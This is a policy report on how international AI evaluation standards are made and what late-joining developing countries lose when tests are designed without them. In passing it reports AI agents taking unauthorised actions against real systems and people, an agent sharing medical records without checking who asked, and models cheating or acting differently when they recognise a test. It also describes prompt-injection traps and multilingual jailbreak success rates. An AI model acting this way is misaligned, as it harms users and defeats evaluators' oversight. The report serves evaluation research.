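South Africa's convenor, Avashlin Moodley, helps lead a joint group on language processing whose work could matter a good deal to late-joining countries. In October 2025, ISO (2025) listed a preliminary project in the group on building and maintaining collections of text for language systems. Nobody had formally proposed the standard yet, so a country whose languages have little digital text could still influence what it would cover.

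SC 42's standards have so far had limited effect. Roberts and Ziosi report that companies are beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001 but few have adopted the others, partly because consortia and government institutes offer overlapping documents. International AI standards could gain force through trade law, as the lamp test did, but only where governments regulate AI in traded goods. Otherwise they depend mostly on customers asking for them or on laws such as the EU's.

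### China's 78 standards

China has put far more people into this work than any other country outside the high-income group. In December 2025, its national committee for SC 42 held a three-day meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that monitors Chinese standards. In November, China had 29 of the roughly 100 delegates at the Chengdu plenary of SC 42's parent committee. SESEC reports that China got a new group on brain-inspired computing set up there, with a Chinese convenor.

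In November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also said that China and several other countries had drafted a guideline on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes.

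The total is hard to interpret because the regulator didn't explain what counts as leading a standard, or how many of the 78 have been published. Nearly two-thirds are for particular sectors, and a standard for using AI in a water network has little bearing on how to test a language model for dangerous abilities. Still, China had almost no part in designing 2G, whereas it has been in SC 42 from the start, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing.

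### The European committee

CEN and CENELEC, Europe's counterparts to ISO and IEC, are writing the standards for the EU's AI Act in a committee called JTC 21. A company that follows these standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, which gives the standards more legal force than anything SC 42 publishes.

Kenya and India have no vote in JTC 21. They can influence it indirectly through SC 42, which set up a group in 2022 to find projects that the two committees could develop together. Roberts and Ziosi confirm that the Europeans will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly, but in other areas the international standards were inadequate for the Act. A late-joining country could therefore persuade SC 42 to accept its position and still find that European law follows a different standard.

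The EU AI Act's timetable has slipped repeatedly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that the Act has faltered and that enforcing it against leading developers is politically fragile. But the Act remains the main source of legal force for evaluations. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Most of the public evaluation bodies in the other jurisdictions can't act on what they find.

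People disagree about how far European rules will spread. After the EU tightened its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems and used them everywhere, because maintaining a weaker version elsewhere wasn't worth the effort. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that companies won't do the same with AI. Under this argument, a company can sell an identical model in Europe and Ghana but prepare the full risk assessment and disclosures only for Europe, which costs little extra because building the model was the expensive part.

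The opposing argument is that Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the JTC 21 standards, requires safety measures in the model itself. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code would probably apply its measures everywhere. Both arguments could be right, since Ghana may get the safer model without the documents its regulator would need to check it.

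### The US centre and the evaluation network

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US government's measurement institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. CAISI can't require anyone to follow its guidelines. In early 2026 it published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of best practices for automated tests, for public comment.

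CAISI also founded an international network of government evaluation bodies in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only member that isn't rich. China, India and Brazil are not members.

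At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. Members have run joint tests of AI models.

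In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work differently depending on where people use it. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's member of the network, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds that this may require multilingual tests.

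The United States is open about wanting to influence the result. NIST says CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the February agreement reflects many of CAISI's efforts. Any government would want its methods to become the common ones, but CAISI had a draft ready while the others were still comparing approaches. Mattli and Büthe attribute this advantage to well-prepared national bodies.

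### What the July 2026 guidance contains

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. It is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they didn't build. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and assumes the evaluator is using an existing test.

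An evaluator who wants to know how well a model answers science questions first has to define the ability she is measuring and explain why a particular benchmark, or published set of test questions, measures it. She checks that the benchmark is hard enough to distinguish between good models and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. She then adjusts her prompts and the model's settings, a process called capability elicitation, because a badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak.

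Elicitation can also inflate a score. If she tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, that prompt may just happen to suit those questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 500 questions, she might use 5 to explore how the model behaves, 375 to improve her prompt and 120 for the final score. She must not look at the 120 until she has finished adjusting the prompt.

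Another language model often grades the tested model's answers, and the evaluator has to compare a sample of those grades with human ones. She runs a small trial before the full test and keeps complete logs. Afterwards she reads some of the logs for signs that the tested model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online, or behaved differently because it recognised a test.

Dividing the questions leaves fewer for the final test, which makes the score less precise. If a model gets about half of 120 questions right, the margin of error is around 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for all 500. For a language with only 100 good test questions, a final set of 25 would give a margin of about 20 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. But an evaluator working in Khmer would have to either write more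 questions or do less tuning.

The guidance leaves out much of what people usually mean by AI safety testing, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It also doesn't cover how to write a new test or interpret a result. Despite the agreement in February, it has no specific step for testing in several languages, although its general advice to make test conditions resemble real use could cover this.

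These omissions are understandable in a first document, because automated tests are cheap and new evaluators will probably start with them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network plans to turn next to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Testing agents is harder and riskier. Schwab and colleagues report that UK AISI recorded 19 cases, in ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people.

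It is hard to tell how much Kenya contributed. Canada, France and Singapore each published a paper on an open question alongside the guidance, but Kenya didn't. The French paper is probably the most useful to a poor country, since it covers what to prioritise when money, computing power and expertise are short. It recommends starting with light tests and going further only if they find something.

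The network's guidance builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a US document, and repeatedly refers evaluators to it for details. A country outside the network could therefore have influenced the international guidance by commenting on the US draft. To do so, it would have needed to know in early 2026 that the draft mattered, and to have someone who could write a useful comment.

### How guidance could become a formal standard

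The network's guidance is voluntary and isn't an international standard in the WTO's sense. To become one, it would have to pass through a body such as ISO. It could do so in several ways, which would give countries outside the network very different amounts of influence.

Normally, a national standards body would propose a project to SC 42 and offer the guidance as a first draft. Eight of the network's ten members have national bodies on the SC 42 list, so they could easily supply the five supporters ISO asks for. The proposal would still have to win a ballot of the participating members, and every member could then suggest changes to the draft. Kenya belongs to the network but isn't on the SC 42 list, so it might have to join SC 42 before it could vote on a text it had helped write.

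ISO and IEC also offer faster routes to approval. An outside organisation can submit its own finished document as a Publicly Available Specification, or a standard can go through a fast-track procedure. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these routes risk corporate capture because the text gets less scrutiny. The main problem for a late-joining country is that it would first see the text after others had settled the structure, much as Cambodia did with its character table.

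NIST is trying a more open approach, which it calls "zero drafts". It collects comments on a preliminary text from a wide range of people, then passes the result to a standards body. This lets people contribute without attending years of meetings. Some campaigners Roberts and Ziosi interviewed were sceptical and thought only full participation would bring real influence.

All of these procedures are slow compared with the pace of AI development. ISO projects usually take 18 to 36 months. If a national body had proposed the July guidance as a standard in September 2026, the standard would have appeared between March 2028 and September 2029. By then evaluators may well have moved on to other methods. Wider participation can slow the procedures further. Some interviewees complained that new arrivals reopened questions the group had almost settled.

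Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that ISO write general standards on well-understood matters, such as what an evaluation report must contain, and leave detailed test methods to faster organisations. For example, an ISO standard might require a company to use a "validated method", and the evaluation network or a private consortium would publish the methods. This seems the most practical arrangement, but it would greatly reduce the value of a seat on SC 42, because members would vote on the general requirement but not on which questions a model had to answer.

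The evaluation network and SC 42 currently have little formal contact. The network isn't among the 29 outside organisations that ISO lists as SC 42's liaison partners, and Roberts and Ziosi describe the committee's relationships with AI safety institutes as weak. The list includes the European Commission, the OECD and the WTO, but no African or Latin American regional organisation.

Guidance can also gain influence without going through ISO. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations of general-purpose models to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the score reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, and external validity means the result holds in real use. To demonstrate this, an evaluator could cite the network's guidance as evidence of good practice. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties for AI providers that are among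 the most demanding Schwab and colleagues found. If those duties become law, their regulators will need test methods too, and the network's will be the easiest to find.

### Companies and private evaluators

AI companies began testing their own models long before any committee agreed on how to do it. Several have published safety frameworks, which typically describe the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. The company chooses both the tests and the thresholds. Some leading developers, including OpenAI, have largely stayed away from formal standards work, according to the people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed.

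Companies have little commercial need for a common AI safety standard, because a chatbot works without an agreed safety test. Phone manufacturers, by contrast, all want 3GPP's specifications to exist, because a phone that doesn't follow them can't connect to a network. Older technology companies do take part in SC 42, and some reportedly place employees on several countries' national committees, which gives them more influence than one country's vote would. One interviewee said that large companies pay people to work 80 hours a week on standards, while campaigners struggle to find five.

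Private evaluators fill some of the gap. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has published an example protocol for evaluating agents. The network's guidance refers evaluators to this protocol, NIST's draft and two academic papers. The network has not yet written its own guidance on agents, so anyone testing one now will probably start from these documents.

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks, has gone further towards formal standards. It is a liaison partner of SC 42 and says its working group on AI risk is collaborating with ISO on testing standards. It has also asked for comments on what current benchmarks fail to measure, and a late-joining country could respond without being a member of any organization.

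Software may come to matter as much as documents. The network recommends that evaluators use existing programs such as Inspect, from UK AISI, or Moonshot, from Singapore. These programs send questions to a model and record its answers, and they come with many public benchmarks installed. A small team will naturally choose from these benchmarks, and each result makes the same benchmark more useful to the next team, which can compare its own score. This is a small-scale example of Arthur's increasing returns. However, the software is open source, so adding a Swahili benchmark should be much easier than amending an ISO standard.

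### Forums that mostly discuss

The ITU has nearly every government as a member, and developing countries know its procedures well. But its AI standards mostly concern the use of AI in telecommunications networks, with some work on areas such as health. Roberts and Ziosi found that these standards mention fairness only in passing. The ITU also runs AI for Good, a programme of events and training. Its summits are useful for learning and making contacts, but they don't produce test methods. More than 11,000 people from 169 countries attended the 2025 summit and a United Nations meeting held with it, according to the ITU.

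The United Nations General Assembly created two further bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI and its effects. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which all member states can speak. Neither has the job of writing standards, but the panel could influence them by drawing attention to risks that existing tests miss.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts it with groups such as the G7, which accept a smaller membership of states with shared political values so that they can agree more easily. The Chinese-led organisation is open to all states and emphasises national sovereignty and development. It doesn't seem to have published any evaluation methods yet. It could become important if China used it to promote the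 standards it has already led elsewhere, or paid for members to build testing laboratories.

Ten governments and a few private organisations are writing most of the detailed test methods for the newest AI models, while the forums where every country can speak are mainly for discussion. The main exception is SC 42, which writes test methods and is open to any national standards body, but it is slow and has concentrated on older kinds of AI.

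### What developing countries have asked for

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same month the evaluation network finished its guidance. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for a substantive role in "setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". It also asked for help building the institutions needed to test and verify AI systems.

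Most of the South Centre's other requests concerned resources. It wanted a global fund to finance AI infrastructure, mandatory sharing of technology, and national control over the data that companies use to train models. It supported open-source AI partly as protection against lock-in to one company's products. These priorities make sense for countries that lack computing power and reliable electricity. Meeting them would also help these countries work on standards, since a country can't test a model without computers and staff.

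The South Centre also asked for "interoperability, not uniformity", so that each country could regulate AI in its own way. This could conflict with its request to take part in common evaluation frameworks, because results are comparable only if everyone measures in the same way. Countries could mostly avoid this conflict by sharing a method and setting their own pass marks. Kenya and Japan could both measure how often a model gives false medical advice, and each set its own limit. They would still have to agree on which languages and illnesses the test should include.

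The African Union's 2024 strategy describes some of the risks African governments care about, including environmental damage, bias, unemployment, and the loss of indigenous knowledge and cultural identity (Okolo and Raji, 2026, *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*). Automated capability tests capture few of these. That may be partly because African countries had little say in what to test, but it is also much easier to grade answers to science questions automatically than to measure the loss of cultural identity.

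The South Centre didn't say which standards committees or evaluation bodies developing countries should be able to join. Every country can already join SC 42, and the Global Dialogue has no test methods for them to work on. The request is most relevant to the evaluation network, which has had the same ten members since it began.

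## What late-joining countries lose when AI tests are designed without them

A country that did not help write an AI test can usually still run it, because many of the prompts and much of the software are public. How much the country loses depends on what the test leaves out and how hard that is to add later.

### Where a test can miss a risk

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot will help people commit fraud. She has to decide which kinds of fraud to cover, write prompts (the requests she will type in), choose languages, decide how to score the answers and set a pass mark. At any of these steps she could miss something that matters in Malawi.

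If a test designer's list of frauds comes from countries where people pay by card, it may omit scams on mobile-money users, and a model could get a perfect score while helping with all of those scams. Tests can miss other local hazards too. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models on prompts about caste, which English-language safety tests often leave out.

The wording of a prompt can also affect how a model responds. One widely used English test includes a request for a guide to cheating in online exams. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites this as a question about how schools cheat in Uganda's national exams. A model might recognise one request as harmful but not the other, or refuse both in English but answer them in Yoruba.

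A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't help with it, so if the evaluator counts only harmful answers, nonsense in Yoruba improves the model's score. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that most of the models it tested understood Yoruba poorly, which made them look safer than they were. This apparent safety can disappear when a model improves. On one set of prompts in Amharic, Akinode and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 3 gave confused or off-topic answers to 50 per cent and harmful answers to 13 per cent. For the later Grok 4.3, the figures were 27 and 18 per cent. The rise in harmful answers is small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

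The pass mark can also hide a failure, depending on what it applies to. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of prompts safely in nine languages but only 40 per cent in the tenth, Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi. Its average is 85 per cent:

(9 × 90 + 40) ÷ 10 = 85

If the pass mark is an average of 80, the model passes. It would pass even if all its Chichewa answers were unsafe, because the average would still be 81. Weighting the languages by number of users makes the problem worse, because the average rises to 89.5 if Chichewa speakers are 1 per cent of users. Malawi would gain little from persuading the evaluator to raise the pass mark to 84, but a rule that every language must reach 80 would catch the failure.

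### What the joint tests found

The evaluation network that includes Kenya has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore ran one model through existing tests, one of which covered fourteen languages. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, said the main purpose was to practise working together.

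The second test, in early 2025, was the first to concentrate on safety in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Another language model scored the answers, and then people who knew each language scored them again.

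By the human scores, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 per cent. Every language was within roughly 10 to 15 points of English, so none failed as badly overall as Chichewa does in the example above. Against the attempts at trickery, though, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In a separate run by Japan's institute, these attacks succeeded against one model 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English. Japanese had weaker protection than English even though Japan is rich, has belonged to the network from the start and supplied some of the prompts.

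The automated scorer's judgements differed from human ones on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones, but on no more than about 5 per cent in Kiswahili. Its most common mistake was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. It also made simpler errors, such as recording that the model had not refused when a Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

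Some prompts didn't suit the places where evaluators used them. Japan's institute had translated 48 prompts from a Japanese collection, so the Telugu test included a question about the parentage of someone in Yokohama. Canada's evaluators pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* made no sense in Canada, where the copyright had expired. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation isn't enough.

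The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. A separate part of the exercise covered cybersecurity.

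The agents did badly in every language. On average, one model behaved acceptably in 46 per cent of tasks and the other in 23 per cent. Across both models, the figure was about 40 per cent in English and 35 per cent in Kiswahili, so language mattered much less than the choice of model. A bigger problem was that two automated scorers disagreed with people on between 15 and roughly 40 per cent of tasks, depending on the scorer and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In most languages the scorers were more lenient than the people, so relying on them would have made the agents look safer.

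### What Kenya's part changed

In the language test, Kenya's institute scored the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. For the agent test, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. These were a small part of the 156-task set, but the other institutes translated the set, so the models were tested on them in every language. Kenya, which isn't a rich country, had added its own hazards to a shared international test within a few months.

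The Kenyan evaluators also noticed behavior that the overall score could not show. Even the safer model sometimes shared patients' medical records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the published record of all three exercises to see what each institute had done, and found no evidence that Kenya ran a model in any of them. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and used its own scoring system. Canada doesn't appear to have run a model either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation, and both countries may have chosen to specialise in other work. The documents are also imprecise about roles. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders of the language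 test, while the full report names Singapore as the leader.

It matters who runs the models because a test result goes out of date when a company releases a new version of its model. If Kenya can't repeat the test itself, it has to wait until another member wants to. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa and found that all depended on temporary grants, free computing credits or partners' schedules. The projects often needed only modest computing. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed about 20 hours of processor time on high-end chips for a study of speech recognition. A steady budget and permanent staff are probably harder to get than the chips.

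### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Akinode and colleagues compared several generations of models in seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Kiswahili and Yoruba. They took 100 harmful English requests and had people correct machine translations of them. They also made a second version with African places, institutions and situations. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model fulfilled:

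| Model | Original requests: English | Original requests: African languages | Adapted requests: English | Adapted requests: African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 15 | 23 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 32 | 17 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

The gap between English and the African languages on the original requests shrank from 12 points with GPT-4o to 2 with GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similarly small gap. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, fulfilled 2 per cent of the requests in English and 58 per cent in Yoruba.

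Adapting the requests made every model less safe in English as well. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, changing the setting made more difference than changing the language. If that holds more widely, an absent country now loses more from other people's choice of hazards than from their choice of languages, at least where people use the best models. This conclusion is tentative because the adapted requests weren't exact equivalents of the originals and differences of a few points could be chance. The automated scorer was also unreliable, agreeing with people on 80 per cent of sampled answers in Kiswahili but only 57 per cent in Amharic.

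*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in October with newer models and ten African languages. It scored how well each model handled risk, out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, got 68.5 and 87.5, and the much smaller Qwen3.5 4B got 36 and 78. Another OpenAI model did the scoring and may have favoured Luna, but only extreme bias would account for differences this large.

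Newer models have narrowed the gap, but mainly the expensive ones. A clinic or school in a poor country may well choose a small open model, because it can run on a cheap computer without a good internet connection.

The South Asian evidence is older and harder to interpret. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri put 500 prompts to ten models in twelve languages, and another model labelled each answer safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. All twelve versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8 per cent of the time. Twelve-way agreement is a very strict test, because even if each version had an independent 84 per cent chance of getting the usual label, all twelve would match only about 12 per cent of the time. It is more worrying that 18.7 per cent of all the answers were unsafe. Most of the models were from 2025 or earlier, and some were small.

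### Who checks the systems already in use

The network tests general-purpose models, but governments and companies use these models, and many simpler kinds of AI, in systems that make decisions about people. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty independent evaluations, published over ten years, of such systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone.

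Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted an evaluation as an audit if it examined the data, behaviour or effects of a particular system that was in use or nearly in use, and produced documented findings. They included work by complete outsiders and work done for an organisation with a stake in the system. They excluded journalism, campaigning and surveys of whether a country is ready for AI. By their strictest definition, the number of audits falls to between ten and fifteen. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

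The count covers only what its two authors could find, so it may miss work in local languages. They also work for Eticas, which carries out audits, so they would benefit if funders paid for more. But even if the true total were several times higher, it would still be tiny compared with the number of systems.

Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government was using to score 3.9 million children for risk. The model got 0.94 on a common measure of accuracy, on which 1 is perfect. But at the threshold the government used, it had missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. As with the average across ten languages, the overall score hid the most important failure. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

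Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of paying customers more than a lack of skill. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas did thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, the German development agency, and found problems worth fixing in every system. Brazil's AI plan sets aside less than half of 1 per cent of its budget of about $4.25 billion for oversight. A seat on a standards committee would do little about the lack of customers, because nobody needs a committee's permission to audit a hospital's software. A development bank could require an audit as a condition of funding a system.

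### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that nearly all the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, are in the Global North, as are the accreditation bodies that approve them and the organisations certified so far. India's accreditation body has only recently begun adapting its rules so it can approve certifiers for this standard.

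The certificate covers an organisation's procedures and records for managing AI, but it doesn't show how any particular system behaves. Suppose a company in Nairobi runs a chatbot that gives farmers advice in Kiswahili. An auditor can check that someone is responsible for the chatbot's risks and that staff have followed the company's testing procedure. If that procedure uses only English prompts, the company could hold a certificate while its chatbot gives dangerous advice about pesticides in Kiswahili.

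The certificate still has some value. A company that has to write down its risks may notice that it never tested in Kiswahili, and a foreign customer gets some evidence that the company is well run. More certifiers in Africa would probably make certificates cheaper there, provided that foreign customers trusted those certifiers, as with the lamp maker's laboratory tests. But the certificate still wouldn't show that a chatbot is safe.

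### How much an absent country can repair

There is a good case that missing the design of an AI test does a country little lasting harm. Nobody needs a committee's approval to extend a test, and both TukaBench and AfriGuard came from researchers who published their prompts for anyone to use. Azime and colleagues also used their prompts to train a small filter for harmful requests, which performed about as well as some much larger models. A developer in Lagos could add such a filter to a product without waiting for a standard to change.

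Translation has also become cheap. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Claude Opus to translate 199 harmful prompts into five Indian languages, and native speakers checked only a small sample. Scoring by hand takes longer but is manageable. The network's language test produced about 1,400 answers per language from two models. If each answer takes three minutes, scoring one language would take 70 hours. Having three people score every answer would take 210 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work for one person.

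Countries can also benefit from safety work they had no part in. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the share of the original harmful requests that the model fulfilled fell from 21 to 3 per cent in Igbo and from 14 to 2 per cent in Chichewa. Nigeria and Malawi, where these languages are spoken, don't belong to the network. They could hardly have achieved as much by running their own tests, since they can't retrain the models.

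These arguments are strongest for missing languages. Translating a test can't add threats its designers didn't think of, such as a mobile-money scam, and translation sometimes fails. Akinode and colleagues found that commercial language models often refused to translate harmful prompts. In the agent test, translation errors caused some of the simulated tools to fail, which made it harder to tell whether the agent was unsafe or stuck. People also have to check the automated scorer in each language. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to compare the scorer's results with human scores on a representative sample, but if that sample is mostly English, evaluators could easily miss a scorer that fails in Amharic.

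On this evidence, joining late explains little of the current safety gap between languages. Japanese had weaker protection than English even though Japan was involved from the start, and Igbo improved greatly even though Nigeria was not involved from the start. The amount of digital text in a language and the size of the model probably matter more. Where a test merely lacks a language, the disadvantage is temporary, or at worst costly but reversible.

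Absent countries have a harder time getting developers to act on their test results. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as hacking in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), and acknowledges there that safety training can weaken outside English. But Adan and colleagues found no African project with documented access to a company's model before its release. If Nigerian researchers publish a good Hausa test, the results will arrive after the model is already in use unless a company chooses to run the test before release or a regulator requires it to.

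## When and where late-joining countries need to take part in AI standards

Malawi is not a participating member of SC 42 and doesn't belong to the evaluation network that wrote the July 2026 guidance. It is late to AI standards much as Cambodia was late to Unicode. Whether it needs to hurry depends on which choices will soon become hard to change, and the earlier cases offer some clues.

| Case | What the early choice fixed, and when | Did a later generation reopen it? | What removed the loss | Grade |
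|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer subscripts | A single control character, within about two years (1998–2000) | No | Nothing | Permanent, but fairly mild |
| Email addresses in local scripts | Latin-only addresses, until the early 2010s | Yes, but most websites still reject the new addresses | Nothing yet | Permanent so far, and mild |
| Domain names in local scripts | Latin-only names, until 2003 | Yes | A converter, and support from browsers | Costly but reversible |
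| Internet addresses in India | The length of an address in 1981, and large early blocks over the next decade or so | Yes, but slowly | Sharing addresses, and IPv6 | Costly but reversible |
| Satellite positions | Priority for early filers, from the 1960s | Yes, in new frequency bands | Votes, and frequencies that few satellites were using | Costly but reversible |
| Burmese characters | A faulty table, in 1999 | Yes, in 2008 | New characters | Temporary |
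| Zawgyi in Myanmar | A rival encoding, between 2006 and about 2014 | No | A government deadline, and converters | Costly but reversible |
| China's part in mobile telephony | Patents on 2G, by the early 1990s | Yes, about every ten years | Research, and a huge home market | Costly but reversible |
| India's rural 5G waveform | Its optional status, in the first 5G release | Yes, about four years later | A national standards organisation, and a rival standard | Temporary, if phone makers use it |

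Phone royalties and poor countries' low attendance at ISO are missing from the table because lateness was not their main cause.

Cambodia could not remove either of the permanent losses itself, because other people controlled the character table and the sign-up pages and had little to gain from changing them. Most of the other losses shrank when somebody with money or market power paid for a workaround, or when a new generation of technology began and little had yet been built on it.

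These cases are a poor sample, though, so they are better evidence of why some losses last than of how many do. People write about a standard when it has caused a dispute, so the table probably overstates how often lateness does harm. According to the World Bank, ISO alone had developed 20,953 standards by 2024. If 50 of them had permanently harmed a late-joining country, that would be only about one in 400. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a lamp maker who gives up on exporting doesn't leave letters in an archive the way Cambodia's officials did.

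### How soon each part of an AI standard becomes hard to change

Work on definitions is probably the most urgent for late-joining countries to take part in. SC 42 published its vocabulary of AI terms in 2022, and Roberts and Ziosi report that it is adding terms for advanced AI. These definitions acquire an installed base as other standards, contracts and laws reuse them, much as a character table does.

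A definition can also determine what evaluators look for. An ISO/IEC report from 2021 treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy. An evaluator who follows it will check whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. That check would not catch a chatbot that writes insulting stories about a caste, because the stories contain no mistakes to count. National bodies can argue for a different definition in SC 42 while the revision is open. Once several laws use the wording, changing it will mean amending all of them.

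Governments partly control how a standard binds their country, because they choose how their laws use it. The World Bank describes four ways for a law to use a standard. It can direct a standards body to write one, offer an existing one as an optional way to comply, refer to it, or copy its text. If the law copies the text or refers to a dated edition, the wording stays fixed until parliament amends the law. Referring to the latest edition avoids this, but it lets a foreign committee change domestic law. For a country that had no say in a standard's definitions, offering it as an optional way to comply is probably the safest choice.

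Test methods are much easier to change. When evaluators switch to a new one, they lose little except some software and the ability to compare new scores with old ones. The main historical parallel is standards committees, where whoever arrives with a draft shapes the text, as CAISI did in the evaluation network. A country therefore needs to take part in the weeks before and after a draft appears. If it misses one draft, another will probably follow fairly soon. According to UK AISI, the network's members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

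The network also left several questions open in February 2026, including, according to UK AISI, how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be. A required line listing the languages tested would take evaluators a minute to fill in and would show readers which languages they had left out.

Shared test questions become harder to change as people publish scores on them. If a benchmark covers ten languages and its maintainers add Chichewa, a model's new average can't be compared with its old one. The maintainers therefore have a reason to refuse the addition, but much less reason to refuse a separate Chichewa section with its own score. Unicode was similar in that adding characters was fairly easy but moving them was impossible. Test questions also lose their value once they appear in training data, and somebody has to write new ones, which gives latecomers repeated chances to contribute.

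MLCommons and the maintainers of programs such as Inspect make many of the decisions about shared tests. The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 added another possible venue, the Trusted AI Commons, a framework for bringing together tools and benchmarks. According to the South Centre, leading AI companies also committed at the summit to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. The commitment is voluntary and the companies report their own progress, but a country with a finished Chichewa test can now ask one of these companies to run it.

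Each government can set its own pass marks, and sometimes it has to. Under an American rule of thumb for hiring, every group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's, so if 50 of every 100 male applicants get an interview, at least 40 of every 100 female applicants should. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

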